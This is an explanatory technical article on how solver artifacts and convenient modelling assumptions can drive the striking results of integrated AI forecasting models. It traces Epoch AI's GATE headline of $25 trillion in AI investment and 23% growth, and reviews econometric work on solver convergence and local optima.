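# Solver artifacts and modelling conveniences in AI forecasting models: how they drive conclusions and how to check for them

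## AI forecasting models and three sources of a striking result

An integrated AI forecasting model is a set of linked equations for estimating how fast artificial intelligence will improve and how that will affect research or the economy. It is called "integrated" because the equations form a loop in which spending on computing power makes AI systems more capable, capable systems take over work that people did, and the extra output pays for more computing power. Economists and AI researchers use such models to ask when AI could do all the work of an AI laboratory, how fast the world economy might grow afterwards, or how much it would be worth spending now to get there sooner.

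Each model has the same five parts. The inputs describe the starting point, such as the size of the world economy or of the largest AI training run so far. The equations relate one quantity to another. The parameters are fixed numbers in those equations, such as how much harder each new idea is to find than the last. The solver is the numerical procedure that computes the model's answer when no exact formula exists. The output is a table of numbers, usually year by year, from which someone picks a headline result.

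### How the equations yield an answer

Some models contain a decision-maker. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from the research group Epoch AI, has a social planner, an imagined person who chooses all the world's saving and investment to maximise people's welfare over time. The quantity the planner maximises, called the objective, is the total satisfaction people get from consumption over future years, with later years counting for less. Constraints limit the planner's choices. For instance, consumption and investment together cannot exceed output, and AI systems cannot use more computing power than exists. The planner has five free choices a year, which divide output between consumption and four kinds of investment, and computing power between training new systems and running existing ones. Over 160 simulated years that makes about 800 numbers, and no formula gives their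 best values. Epoch AI therefore uses gradient descent, a procedure that starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts every number slightly in the direction that raises the objective, until the gains become tiny or it reaches its step limit.

A simulation applies the modeller's rules one time step after another, without searching for the best plan. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) simulates AI progress this way. At each step, the size of the largest training run determines the share of tasks that AI can do, and that share speeds up growth in the next step. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) runs its simulation many times with different parameter values to get a range of dates for the AI 2027 scenario, a story of rapid AI progress. Spending in a simulation largely follows preset rules. In Davidson's model, for example, the human labour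 in chip research grows by about 17% a year once investors recognise AI's potential. Because such a simulation does not calculate an optimal level of investment, its surprising results tend to concern the speed of AI progress.

Other models are small enough for pencil and paper. The standard growth equation is

$$\dot{A} = kA^{r}$$

where $A$ is some measure of AI capability, $\dot{A}$ is its rate of change, $k$ is a constant and $r$ sets the strength of the feedback. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, goes through the cases: growth is exponential when $r$ equals 1, slower than that below 1, and above 1 it reaches infinity at a definite date. Richer equations can still give way to algebra. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), AI software improves itself at an ever faster rate if and only if one combination of parameters exceeds 1. A model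 solved this way has no solver to go wrong. The price is that its author has to keep the equations simple enough to solve, and simplicity can produce striking results too.

### The CES production function

A production function is a formula that turns inputs into output. The kind that recurs across AI forecasting is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function; *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical summary of Davidson's simulation, has three of them at its core, for ordinary goods, chip research and software research. For two tasks of equal weight it reads

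$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}Z^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Let $X$ be the work done on a task that AI can do and $Z$ the work done on a task that only people can do. The substitution parameter ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Start with both inputs at 1, so that output is also 1, then pour AI into the first task and leave the second alone:

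| ρ | σ | Output when X = 100 | Output as X grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 30 | no ceiling |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | no ceiling |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.3 | 4 |
| −0.65 | 0.61 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| −5 | 0.17 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

When ρ is above 0, the tasks are substitutes, and enough of one makes up for a shortage of the other. At ρ = 0 the formula divides by zero, but its limit as ρ approaches 0 is the Cobb–Douglas function, $Y = \sqrt{XZ}$. Output still grows without bound as one input increases, but a hundredfold increase in that input raises output only tenfold. When ρ is below 0, the tasks are complements. As $X$ grows, $X^{\rho}$ shrinks towards zero, and output approaches a ceiling that depends only on the human task.

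Most bottlenecks in AI forecasts are ceilings of this kind. Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5. *GATE* uses a default of −0.65 and lets users choose any value from −5 to −0.2. In the two-task example, that range moves the ceiling from 1.15 to 32 times the starting output. *GATE* excludes zero and positive values to keep bottlenecks in the model. The CES form also implicitly assumes that one number describes how easily every task substitutes for every other, in every year, however much AI changes the work.

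### One saving problem, three sources

Suppose, according to a model's output, a household with 100 sacks of grain should eat fewer than 20 and save the rest. Such a drastic result can come from a solver that got the model's answer wrong, from a convenient assumption in a model that was solved correctly, or from something else in the model that still gives the result when either the solver or the assumption is changed.

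The first source is the solver. The household lives for two periods, has no income in the second, and sees its savings grow fourfold in between. It values eating $c$ sacks at $\ln c$, so each extra sack is worth less than the one before. If it saves $s$, the objective is $\ln(100-s) + \ln(4s)$, whose slope is $1/s - 1/(100-s)$. The slope is zero at $s = 50$, so the household should save half. A gradient procedure that moves $s$ by ten times the slope at each step and stops after ten steps returns 83 if it starts from a guess of 90, and 17 if it starts from 10. Both numbers are solver artifacts, meaning features of the output that the numerical procedure caused and that the model's true solution lacks.

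Epoch AI warns in GATE's documentation that the model's predictions may contain errors of this sort and become unreliable for some parameter values. A programming mistake causes a similar problem, even when the numerical procedure is sound, because the output again isn't the solution to the model's written equations. Lifland and Jurkovic reported one such bug, which shifted the median date in one version of their forecast by about nine months.

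A striking result can also come from a modelling convenience, an assumption adopted because it makes a model easier to write, solve or estimate, and not because evidence favours it. Suppose the household has a perfect solver, but $\ln c$ is replaced with $c$, so that a sack of grain is worth as much to a full household as to a starving one. The objective becomes $(100-s) + 4s = 100 + 3s$, which rises with every sack saved, so the best plan is to save all 100 and eat nothing. With the logarithm, the best plan is to save 50.

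The growth equation $\dot{A} = kA^{r}$ contains a convenience of the same type. Raising $A$ to a power is a simple way to vary the strength of feedback, but it makes every path that outgrows an exponential reach infinity at a fixed date. Ord shows that under a similar equation, $\dot{A} = A\log A$, $A$ outgrows every exponential but always stays finite. Conveniences can also push results down. GATE's builders held technology outside AI constant, partly to keep the computation manageable. When Epoch AI (2025) announced the model in *GATE*, it acknowledged that progress in other technologies would make growth even faster.

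The final case removes the fourfold return and gives the household nine later years without income. It has to live on 100 sacks for ten years, so it should eat 10 now and save 90. A formula gives 90, and so does a search through every whole number from 0 to 100. The result doesn't depend on the logarithm either, since any rule under which extra grain is worth less and less favours ten equal years. If savings earn 4% a year and the utility function is $c^{1-\eta}/(1-\eta)$, where a higher η means that extra grain loses its value faster, the recommended saving falls only from 92 to 89 sacks as η rises from 0.5 to 2. The 90 comes from assuming nine years without income. The calculation can't show whether those years are coming, and a household that expects a harvest next summer should ignore the advice, however robust the calculation is.

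Forecasters have partly tested whether AI timelines depend on one model's equations. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), the successor to the AI 2027 model, put the full automation of coding at about 2032. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, then built a deliberately simpler model. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), most of 40 sampled runs reach 99% automation of AI research and development by the early to mid-2030s. The two milestones differ, and METR chose a path for computing power that approximates the other model's after 2030. The rough agreement is therefore only some evidence that the date does not depend on one set of equations, and it is no evidence about the path of computing power that the models share.

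### Why AI forecasts are exposed

Any economic model can go wrong in these ways, but AI is a hard case, partly because there are so few data to test a bad assumption against. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers' labour in AI research. By their derivation, AI that improves its own software could set off runaway progress on a fixed stock of chips if σ is above 1, and very probably could not if σ is below 1. They had 27 observations, each covering one of four laboratories in one year. A standard CES function gave σ = 2.58, which makes labour an easy substitute for computing power. A second version, in which research depends on how many experiments a laboratory can run near the scale of its largest models, gave −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory,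 but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean no substitution.

Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which equation is right. The data were not enough to tell, so the answer depended on which equation they chose. They also had to assume, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that every laboratory used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year.

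The AI Futures Project also acknowledges that only some of its parameter values rest on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". When it rebuilt its timelines model in 2025, the median date for full coding automation became three to five years later. The team's views changed more because of better modelling of AI research than because of new evidence.

The models also extrapolate far beyond the available data. By default in GATE, AI can perform every task in the economy after a training run of $10^{36.5}$ units of effective compute, meaning physical computation multiplied by a factor for better algorithms. That is about 63 billion times the largest run at the model's start in 2025, which is $5 \times 10^{25}$, and there are no observations of AI at that scale. A good fit to past data is weak evidence that a model will hold so far beyond them. As *The Singularity Has a Distribution*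 (2026) recounts, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve in 1960 to two thousand years of world population, and the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026.

Feedback can also produce a striking result, because it turns small errors into large ones. Suppose the growth equation starts with $A = 1$ and $k = 0.5$, so that capability initially grows at 50% a year. After ten years, capability is 58 if $r$ is 0.9, 148 if $r$ is 1, 1,024 if $r$ is 1.1, and infinite if $r$ is 1.2. No one can measure $r$ for AI research to within 0.1, and in a model with this much feedback, a small solver error or a small simplification made for convenience can change the headline result as much as a real discovery about AI.

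### The order of checks

It makes sense to establish that a number is the model's answer before arguing about the assumptions behind it, and to examine the assumptions before comparing the model with the world. For an AI forecast that gives the following order:

1. Trace the headline number to the equations and inputs that produce it.
2. Check that the solver has found the solution.
3. Refine the time steps, grids and approximations.
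4. Look for choices stuck at a limit, such as zero or everything.
5. Look for growth curves that reach infinity at a fixed date.
6. Replace the assumptions that are there to keep the model solvable.
7. Vary the parameters and the structure.
8. Re-run the model, and rebuild it independently.
9. Test it against data that played no part in fitting it.

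## Tracing a headline number to its source: the $25 trillion investment result

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports two headline results from Epoch AI's GATE model. Under the model's default settings, the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output, and the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027. For comparison, OpenAI's Stargate project was a $500 billion commitment, and world growth has recently averaged about 3% a year.

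The model calculates both numbers from the loop that links investment, computing power, automation and output, and from the planner's choices within it. Tracing a headline number means following the equations back to the parameters and starting values, and then asking where those came from.

### What the money buys

The planner can spend AI money on chips (and the factories and data centres they need), hardware research or software research. Hardware research makes new chips cheaper per unit of computation, while software research gets more out of every chip, old or new. Both kinds of research have steeply diminishing returns. In the *GATE* paper, the growth rate of hardware efficiency is proportional to research spending raised to the power 0.14, so ten times the spending makes efficiency grow only 1.4 times as fast. Doubling the starting rate of 27.5% a year would take about 140 times the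 starting budget of $100 billion, or $14 trillion a year.

Chips get more expensive the faster the planner buys them. Suppose the world adds a fraction $x$ of its existing chip stock in one year. The cost, as a multiple of what the whole stock is worth at list price, is

$$\frac{(1+ax)^{\chi}-1}{\chi a}$$

where $\chi$ is the cost exponent, 4 by default, and $a$ is the adjustment timescale, 2 years by default. A tiny purchase costs the list price. Larger ones cost much more:

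| Chips added in one year, as a share of the stock | Total cost, as a multiple of the stock's value | Average price, as a multiple of list price |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 1.3 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 200% | 78 | 39 |
| 545% | 2,500 | 460 |

The last row corresponds to the headline. GATE starts with enough chips to perform $10^{28}$ operations a year, and a dollar buys chips that perform $10^{18}$ operations a year, so the starting stock is worth about $10 billion. If the planner spent the whole $25 trillion on chips, it would get about $54 billion worth. Even replacing the 30% of chips that wear out each year costs 2.3 times their list price.

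The default compute stock of $10 billion is an odd starting point. Epoch AI took published estimates of the world's AI computing capacity, which were ten to thirty times higher than its default, and reduced them because not all of that capacity could go to training AI. It also set initial spending on compute at $200 billion a year, twenty times the value of the stock. If the initial stock were ten times larger, investing $25 trillion would multiply it by about 3.5 in a year, after wear, instead of about 6.

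### How computing power becomes automated tasks

GATE treats all AI training as one continuous run and adds each year's training compute to the total. A piecewise-linear function then turns the logarithm of that total into the share of the world's tasks that AI can do. With the default values the function is

$$f = \begin{cases} 0.1 & \text{if } C \le 10^{30.6} \\ 0.1 + 0.9 \times \dfrac{\log_{10} C - 30.6}{5.9} & \text{if } 10^{30.6} < C \le 10^{36.5} \\ 1 & \text{if } C > 10^{36.5} \end{cases}$$

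where $C$ is effective training compute, with a bonus for letting models think longer when they run. The share stays at 10% until $C$ reaches a threshold. After that, every tenfold increase in compute automates another 15% of tasks, until AI can do everything at 36.5 orders of magnitude. The 5.9 in the formula comes from a parameter called the FLOP gap, the range of compute over which automation happens (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). Epoch AI sets it at 55% of the distance between the largest training run at the start of 2025 and the compute needed for full automation.

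The bonus greatly reduces the training compute needed to cross the threshold. By default, using up to $10^5$ times more compute to run a model is as good as having trained it with $10^{2.5}$ (about 316) times more. With the bonus, the largest training run at the start, $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, counts as $10^{28.2}$, and a run about 230 times larger, or roughly $1.1 \times 10^{28}$ operations, is enough to cross the threshold. The chips in GATE's version of 2025 can perform $10^{28}$ operations a year, so using them all for training would nearly reach the threshold in a year.

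### Where the 23% growth comes from

Output depends on labour and ordinary capital:

$$Y = A\,T^{0.65}K^{0.35}$$

Here $A$ is a constant, $K$ is capital such as buildings and machines, and $T$ combines the work done on all tasks through a CES function with the default ρ of −0.65. AI systems can work alongside people on automated tasks. The number of "digital workers" on a task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed to match one person. The compute needed to match one person ranges from $10^{15}$ operations a year for the easiest task to $10^{24}$ for the hardest.

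A rough upper limit on the gain from automating a share $f$ of tasks is easy to work out by hand. Suppose digital workers are so plentiful that the automated tasks never limit output, and that everyone who used to do those tasks moves to the remaining ones, as GATE assumes by default. Each remaining task then has $1/(1-f)$ times as many people. With the CES function, this makes $T$ proportional to $(1-f)^{1/\rho-1}$, or $(1-f)^{-2.54}$, so output is proportional to $(1-f)^{-1.65}$.

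Even with no additional ordinary capital, raising the automated share from 10% to 20% multiplies output by $(0.9/0.8)^{1.65}$, or 1.21. Raising it from 10% to 30% multiplies output by 1.51, and from 10% to 50% by 2.6. This is why partial automation has such a large effect in GATE even though the tasks are complements. Potlogea and Ho were surprised that growth could pass 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated.

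The chip purchases explain the timing of the growth. If the planner spends $25 trillion on chips in 2025, the stock is about six times larger at the start of 2026, and better software makes it equivalent to about ten times the original stock. Using between half and all of that for training during 2026 raises the automated share to between 20% and 25%. The hand formula then allows output to rise by 21% to 35%, so growth of 23% in 2027 is within the expected range. This estimate is crude because tasks AI has just learned to do can take up to 100,000 times the normal compute to run, which delays some of the gain.

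It is still good enough to show where the result comes from. The 23% depends on how close the automation threshold is to the starting point, and little on evidence about the economy in 2027.

### Why the planner would spend $25 trillion

The planner maximises the sum

$$\sum_{t=1}^{160} e^{-(\beta-g_L)(t-1)}\,\frac{c_t^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta}$$

where $c_t$ is consumption per person in year $t$, $\beta$ is the 5% annual discount rate, $g_L$ is population growth of 0.25%, and $\eta$, at 1.45, sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. By default the planner also knows the whole future, including that AI will eventually be able to do every task.

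Potlogea and Ho explain the $25 trillion by pointing to wages. People around the world earn about $50 trillion a year from work, and AI that could do all of it would capture much of that value. If full automation would otherwise arrive in ten years, getting it a year sooner is worth up to $50 trillion in that year, or about $30 trillion today at a 5% annual discount rate. If people will be twice as rich by then, an extra dollar counts for only 37% as much, which lowers the value to about $11 trillion. In either case, a planner who is sure that automation is coming would pay trillions to speed it up.

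Wages are only a stand-in for the planner's gain, because a planner for the whole world cares how much the world produces, not whether a person or the owner of an AI system gets the pay. If AI doubled the amount of work done on every task, it would multiply output by $2^{0.65}$, a 57% increase. That is about $63 trillion a year in a $110 trillion world economy, so the wage bill is about the right size for this argument.

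The wage argument does not justify spending as much as $25 trillion, though. By the cost formula, spending $3 trillion on chips would add 300% to the starting stock, and spending $25 trillion would add 545%. After wear, spending eight times as much would give a stock only 1.7 times as large. If effective compute grows threefold a year from then on, the larger stock is a head start of under six months. If each year gained is worth $30 trillion, that head start is worth about $14 trillion, but it costs an extra $22 trillion. If compute grew faster, the head start would be worth even less.

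Two things probably explain the gap. Some of the money goes to hardware and software research, where it also takes trillions to make much difference. More importantly, once AI in GATE can do every task, it can replace today's workers, and the world can also build more workers the way it builds factories. A year's delay therefore holds back all the growth that follows, so avoiding it is worth far more than one year's wages.

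Most of the $25 trillion is therefore the premium, above the normal price, for getting chips quickly, and the cost exponent sets the size of that premium. The result implies that the world should add about five times its existing stock of AI chips in one year, which sounds like more than chip factories could produce at any price.

The planner can jump to this level in the first year because nothing in the model ties its first choices to what the world did in 2024. Epoch AI gives this reason in the model's FAQ for why investment at the start of a simulation can look so different from the real figure. The cost formula penalises rapid growth in the chip stock, but GATE has no separate penalty for a sudden jump in spending. Most of the money could come from existing saving, since the world already saves about 27% of its output, or $30 trillion a year. At the model's launch, *GATE* described the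 planner as taking much of the money from conventional capital, such as buildings and ordinary machines.

### Where the parameters come from

The trace ends at a handful of numbers. These are the ones that do most of the work in the two headlines:

| Parameter | Default | Allowed range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute for full automation | $10^{36.5}$ | $10^{33}$ to $10^{41}$ | A 2020 estimate that compared AI training with the human brain and evolution |
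| FLOP gap | 55% | 40% to 80% | Expected automation over the next decade, plus judgement |
| Run-time bonus | $10^5$ | $10^3$ to $10^7$ | Studies of trading training compute for run-time compute |
| Starting compute for running AI | $10^{28}$ a year | $10^{27}$ to $10^{29}$ | Estimates of chips sold, cut tenfold |
| Cost exponent for chips | 4 | 3 to 5 | Judgement that chips are harder to scale up than ordinary capital |
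| Adjustment timescale for chips | 2 years | 1 to 4 years | Construction times of 635 chip factories |

The cost exponent has the weakest basis and a large effect on the dollar figure. *GATE* uses an exponent of 2 for ordinary capital and assumes a substantially higher one for chips because the chip supply chain is hard to expand. That is a sensible reason to choose a number above 2, but not a reason to choose 4 in particular. Adding 200% to the stock in a year costs 21 times the stock's value if the exponent is 3, and 312 times if it is 5. A higher exponent could raise or lower the headline figure, because a planner facing steeper costs would also buy fewer chips. The factory data are better evidence, but they show how long a plant takes to build, not how much extra it costs to build many plants at once.

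### How Epoch AI and its reviewers read the result

Epoch AI never presented either number as a forecast. Potlogea and Ho call growth of 23% in 2027 "extremely unlikely", and the launch announcement for *GATE* listed the planner's huge first-year spending among the model's unrealistic predictions. They draw two qualitative lessons from GATE, that growth can speed up well before AI can do everything and that the world may be investing too little in AI. They consider the $25 trillion at least some evidence for the second.

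Potlogea and Ho offer several reasons why real investors spend so much less. AI companies capture only a small part of the benefits of their research. Investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes on their profits, doubt that AI will manage physical work, or follow the crowd. GATE may also be wrong in ways that investors can see. Potlogea and Ho can't tell which reason matters most. Adding an incentive problem and some investor doubt to the model lowered the figure only to about 15% of world output.

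The $25 trillion result is weaker evidence of underinvestment than it sounds. GATE's planner is certain that AI will automate every task once training reaches a known amount of compute, and anyone who doubts this has good reason to invest less. So the gap between $25 trillion and actual spending mostly reflects how much investors' beliefs differ from GATE's assumptions. It would be evidence of underinvestment only if there were independent reasons to believe those assumptions, and the table above gives few.

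Ben Golub, an economist, raised another problem with the underinvestment reading in a review that Epoch AI published. Companies ignore the benefits of their research to others, but they also ignore the harms, such as dangerous weapons and political instability, so it is not obvious that they do too little AI research. Golub was otherwise enthusiastic and recommended publishing the paper after revisions. He thought its treatment of hardware and software would become a benchmark for economists. His only real disagreement was with the idea that the world accumulates AI labour. He thought it accumulates ideas, software and specialised equipment, while people switch digital workers on and off as needed. He left his other points for follow-up work. One was a significant limitation, that the substitution parameter is fixed even though the way people and AI work together will probably change as AI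 improves. He suspected that many of the model's qualitative predictions might not hold after such a change. He also asked for the reasons behind the formulas, especially the adjustment costs on capital.

Golub's comment about presentation is the most useful one for tracing the number. He came away without a simple version of the main mechanism that he could quickly explain to a colleague. A short explanation of the $25 trillion might be roughly that a planner who knows AI will do all the world's work will spend almost any amount to get there sooner, and in GATE getting there sooner is very expensive.

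Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who spent about three hours on the paper, thought GATE was too cautious. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, he argued that it leaves out the most important possibility, that AI systems become much better than people at research and speed up their own improvement, and he called its assumptions on this point "fatal". Even the website's most aggressive preset scenario was much slower than he considered likely. He also couldn't tell which parts of the model affected the results, giving the compute used to run AI as an example. In the trace above, that compute matters a great deal for the 2027 result, because the run-time bonus alone moves the starting point 2.5 orders of magnitude closer to the threshold.

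On their podcast, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin both put the chance of 20% growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand, and reading the GATE paper hardly changed their estimates (Benzell and Fradkin, 2025, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*). Benzell argued that perhaps a quarter of jobs can be done remotely, and that nearly all of them would have to be automated by 2027 to get close to 20%, since there is no time to build robots for the other jobs. GATE does not distinguish between physical and office work.

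They also tried the model on its website. Changing the FLOP gap from 55% to 40% delayed the big rise in growth by a year, from 2027 to 2028, which Fradkin found suspicious for a parameter whose value nobody knows. Benzell set the compute needed for full automation to the highest value the site allowed and still got growth of about 10% a year within a decade. He thought a useful model should be able to produce a future without a takeoff. He also wanted to remove the planner, and had told one of GATE's developers to let users set the saving rate themselves, because governments and politics, not a single planner, decide how much the world invests.

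They concluded that GATE is good for getting economists and AI researchers to talk about the same quantities, but not for prediction. Benzell added that when plausible-looking inputs give an absurd answer, either the world is about to change enormously or some of the inputs are silly, and he leaned towards the second.

### A procedure for tracing any headline

The same steps work for other models, whether they contain a planner or not.

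1. **Write down exactly what the number is.** Note the units, the year, the settings and the version of the model. When Epoch AI launched GATE in March 2025, it gave the first-year investment as 20% of world output, or nearly $20 trillion. The $25 trillion came three months later, and neither announcement explains the difference.

2. **Follow the equations backwards.** Start from the output and find the equation that produces it, then the equations that produce its inputs, until only parameters and starting values remain. Leave out anything that can't affect the number. GATE's cap on computing power from waste heat, for example, is $2 \times 10^{38}$ operations a year, far too high to matter in 2025.

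3. **Turn money into physical quantities.** A sum in dollars can hide a price that no one would pay or an amount that no one could build.

4. **Check the explanations against the formulas.** To illustrate adjustment costs, Epoch AI gives a milder case with an exponent of 2 and a timescale of one year, and states that investing an amount equal to the whole stock would lose around 70% of the money. The formula gives a loss of 27%. The 70% is close to the share that is kept, so someone may have mixed up the two.

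5. **Compare the default values across documents.** Epoch AI lists the returns to hardware and software research among the parameters that matter most. The online documentation gives them as 5.2 and 1.25. The exponents in the *GATE* paper imply 1.8 and 0.44. The difference is not a detail, because software progress slows down when its return is below 1, even if investment keeps rising. Only the code can settle which values produced the headline.

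6. **Find out what each important parameter rests on.** Separate measurements from estimates borrowed from other fields and from plain guesses. Start with the parameters that move the headline most.

7. **Reproduce the number by hand.** Use the two or three most important equations and round figures. An answer within a factor of two or three usually means that the trace has found the right mechanism. If the hand calculation is far off, either it is missing something important or the model's answer is wrong, and it is time to check the solver.

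## Checking that the solver has found the solution

The hand calculation did not fully explain GATE's $25 trillion of spending, because most of that spending cost more than the resulting head start was worth. Growth after full automation may well account for the difference. But a solver that stopped before reaching the best plan could leave the same gap, and its output would look just as complete.

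### How a gradient solver works

Before each adjustment to the plan, a gradient solver calculates a slope for every number in it. The slope is how much the objective would rise if that number increased slightly and the others stayed the same. Every slope is zero at a smooth peak, so solvers usually stop when the slopes are small.

GATE's solver searches only for the planner's five free choices in each year, because those choices determine the best way to spread workers and AI systems across tasks. The optimisation horizon is 160 years, but the program outputs only the first 80.

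The search ends when the slopes, taken together, fall below a tolerance, or when the solver reaches a maximum number of steps. GATE's technical appendix gives neither number and doesn't describe the starting guess. Either way, the program outputs its final plan as the optimal one. At extreme settings the solver may fail to converge, and the website then usually shows an error message. In his review, Golub asked Epoch AI to explain, at least briefly, how it solves the model in the main text.

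The amount of computing the search needs also limits what GATE can represent. In one optional setting, the planner underestimates the returns to research. The solver uses that underestimate to find the best plan for all 160 years at once, and a simulation then works out what the plan would really produce. Epoch AI did not let the planner revise the plan each year as research goes better than expected, because that would need far more computing.

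### Stopping too soon

Take the household that has 100 sacks of grain, lives for two periods and sees its savings grow fourfold in between. The best plan is to save 50. A solver that starts from 90 and moves by ten times the slope at each step will get there eventually, but the answer it returns depends on the tolerance:

| Solver stops when the slope falls below | Steps taken | Sacks saved |
|---|---|---|
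| 0.01 | about 115 | 62 |
| 0.001 | about 390 | 51 |
| 0.0001 | about 680 | 50.1 |

With a tolerance of 0.01, the solver stops while the household is still saving 12 sacks too many, even though each step by then adds only about 0.001 to an objective of about 9. The mistake lowers the household's welfare only a little, about as much as losing 3% of its grain in both periods, because the objective is nearly flat near its maximum. But a small welfare loss doesn't mean the saving figure is accurate enough to quote. The $25 trillion can be wrong in the same way, because it is one of the planner's choices and not a measure of welfare.

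Two programs can both report a solution to the same estimation problem even though one answer has several correct digits and the other has none. The econometricians McCullough and Renfro list the stopping rule and the convergence criterion among the causes. In *Econometric software reliability and nonlinear estimation in EViews*, Lilien (2000) responded to a critical review of the statistics package EViews on behalf of its maker. He reported that it performed about as well as its rivals once he had corrected errors in the review and adjusted the tolerances. So the program could solve the problems, but anyone who had relied on the original settings may have had inaccurate answers.

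Tolerance matters more when the solver has to finish another calculation before it can evaluate each trial plan. Dubé, Fox and Su (2009), in *Improving the Numerical Performance of BLP ... Demand Estimation*, studied a model that economists use to estimate how buyers respond to prices. For every trial set of parameters, an inner loop adjusts the products' unmeasured appeal until the predicted market shares match the real ones. The inner loop may run thousands of times, so stopping it early saves time. But Dubé and colleagues showed that the resulting errors carry over into the outer search for the best parameters, which may fail to converge or may stop at a point that isn't an optimum.

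In the household example, even a small inner error can change the solver's answer a lot. Suppose the solver measures the slope by comparing two plans 0.01 sacks apart, and each value of the objective is wrong by up to 0.0001. The measured slope can then be wrong by up to 0.02, and the solver may stop anywhere between 29 and 71 sacks.

Dubé and colleagues recommended removing the inner loop and giving its equations to the solver as constraints. This method, published in 2012, produces the same estimates as a carefully run inner loop.

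### What a convergence message is worth

McCullough and Vinod (2003), in *Verifying the Solution from a Nonlinear Solver*, tried to reproduce a published model of voter turnout with several statistics packages. Four could not maximise the objective. A fifth agreed to 11 significant digits with a benchmark from a sixth package, which used exact formulas for the slopes.

The result alarmed the economist Joachim Wagner (2003), who asked a users' mailing list *How much can we trust Stata's non-linear solver(s)?* He quoted McCullough and Vinod's warning that when a program reports convergence, the researcher's job "is only beginning". They proposed four checks:

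- Are all the slopes zero?
- Did the search approach the solution at the speed expected of that kind of solver?
- Does the objective curve downwards in every direction?
- If you fix one parameter at a series of values and optimise the others each time, does the objective fall away in the shape that the statistics assume?

McCullough and Vinod also concluded that the voting data held too little information to support the model, even at the correct solution. One reason was a very large condition number, the ratio of the objective's largest curvature to its smallest. Wiggins (2003), replying on the same list for Stata's maker, disagreed. Stata reached the solution in eight steps and matched the benchmark objective to eight digits. Changing the variables' units moved the condition number from 6.5 billion to as little as 240,000 or as much as 52 billion, but the statistical tests gave the same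 results each time. Wiggins thought the four checks were good suggestions but doubted that a large condition number proves much. The same caution applies to AI models, where measuring investment in trillions of dollars instead of dollars could change the condition number as much.

Wiggins also explained a case in which the answer depended entirely on the stopping rule. The economist Houston Stokes had run a textbook example through seven packages and got different results. One variable predicted a yes-or-no outcome perfectly, so the fit kept improving as its coefficient grew, and the best value was infinite. The packages that kept the variable returned values from 4.4 to 8.1. Wiggins defended them because they agreed on every other coefficient. A careful user would have seen the problem from their huge margins of error for the bad one. A planner model usually gives no margins of error, so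 the sign to look for is a headline number that keeps growing whenever the solver runs for longer.

In the same journal, Shachar and Nalebuff (2004), who had built the voting model, published a comment on *Verifying the Solution from a Nonlinear Solver*, and McCullough and Vinod (2004) published a reply.

### More than one peak

A solver can pass every test of slope and curvature and still return a local optimum, a plan that is better than everything near it but not the best overall. Suppose the household's first 60 saved sacks grow fourfold as before, but every sack beyond 60 grows fortyfold. The best plan is now to save 77 sacks, which leaves 23 to eat now and 920 later. Saving 50 still leaves 50 now and 200 later, and small changes to that plan still make the household worse off. A solver that starts below 60 therefore returns 50, and one that starts above 60 returns 77. Switching from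 saving 50 to saving 77 is worth as much to the household as 45% more grain in both periods.

GATE has a similar shape around its automation threshold. Just below the threshold, a small increase in training compute automates nothing, but a large enough one automates a great deal. A solver that starts from a low-investment plan might stop there and return a modest, believable figure, so this kind of artifact can make a result too low as well as too high.

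Epoch AI published GATE's technical appendix with two bracketed drafting notes still in it. One is a suggestion to describe anything the solver does to avoid "getting stuck at a local optimum". The other is a suggestion to discuss a remark by Ege Erdil, who started the project, that GATE's problem differs from those economists usually solve and needs a different method. The appendix does neither. The notes are not evidence that GATE's solver gets stuck, but the appendix describes no safeguard that readers could rely on.

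The best evidence of how much this can matter comes from the same kind of demand model that Dubé and colleagues studied. Knittel and Metaxoglou (2014), in *Estimation of Random-Coefficient Demand Models*, estimated it on two well-known data sets, one for cars and one for breakfast cereals. They used 11 algorithms, 50 starting points and two tolerances for the inner loop. For cars they found seven local optima, and they used each one to predict the effects of an imaginary merger between General Motors and Chrysler:

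| Objective (lower is a better fit) | Change in firms' profits ($ million) | Change in consumer welfare ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 157.79 | 2,658 | −5,093 |
| 167.63 | 1,697 | −2,739 |
| 204.56 | 668 | −1,926 |
| 211.36 | 1,427 | −3,550 |
| 218.56 | 568 | −1,977 |
| 226.59 | 1,080 | −2,731 |
| 248.14 | 3,729 | −7,369 |

The solutions at 211.36 and 218.56 fit the data almost equally well, but the predicted rise in profits is 2.5 times larger in one than in the other. With slightly different data, their ranking might have been reversed. For the best-selling car, the choice of algorithm and starting point also caused about twice as much spread in estimated price sensitivity as ordinary sampling error did. Yet of the 22 published papers that Knittel and Metaxoglou listed as using this kind of model, only three mentioned trying several starting points, and none reported checking that the slopes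 were zero.

Dubé and colleagues got a more reassuring result on the cereal data, where a strong solver reached the same optimum from all 50 starting points. Knittel and Metaxoglou also found only one local optimum for cereals, although their runs stopped in many other places. So when runs give different answers, there can be several real optima, or some runs may have failed to reach the only one. The slopes and curvature at each stopping point can distinguish these cases, and for cars they suggested several real optima.

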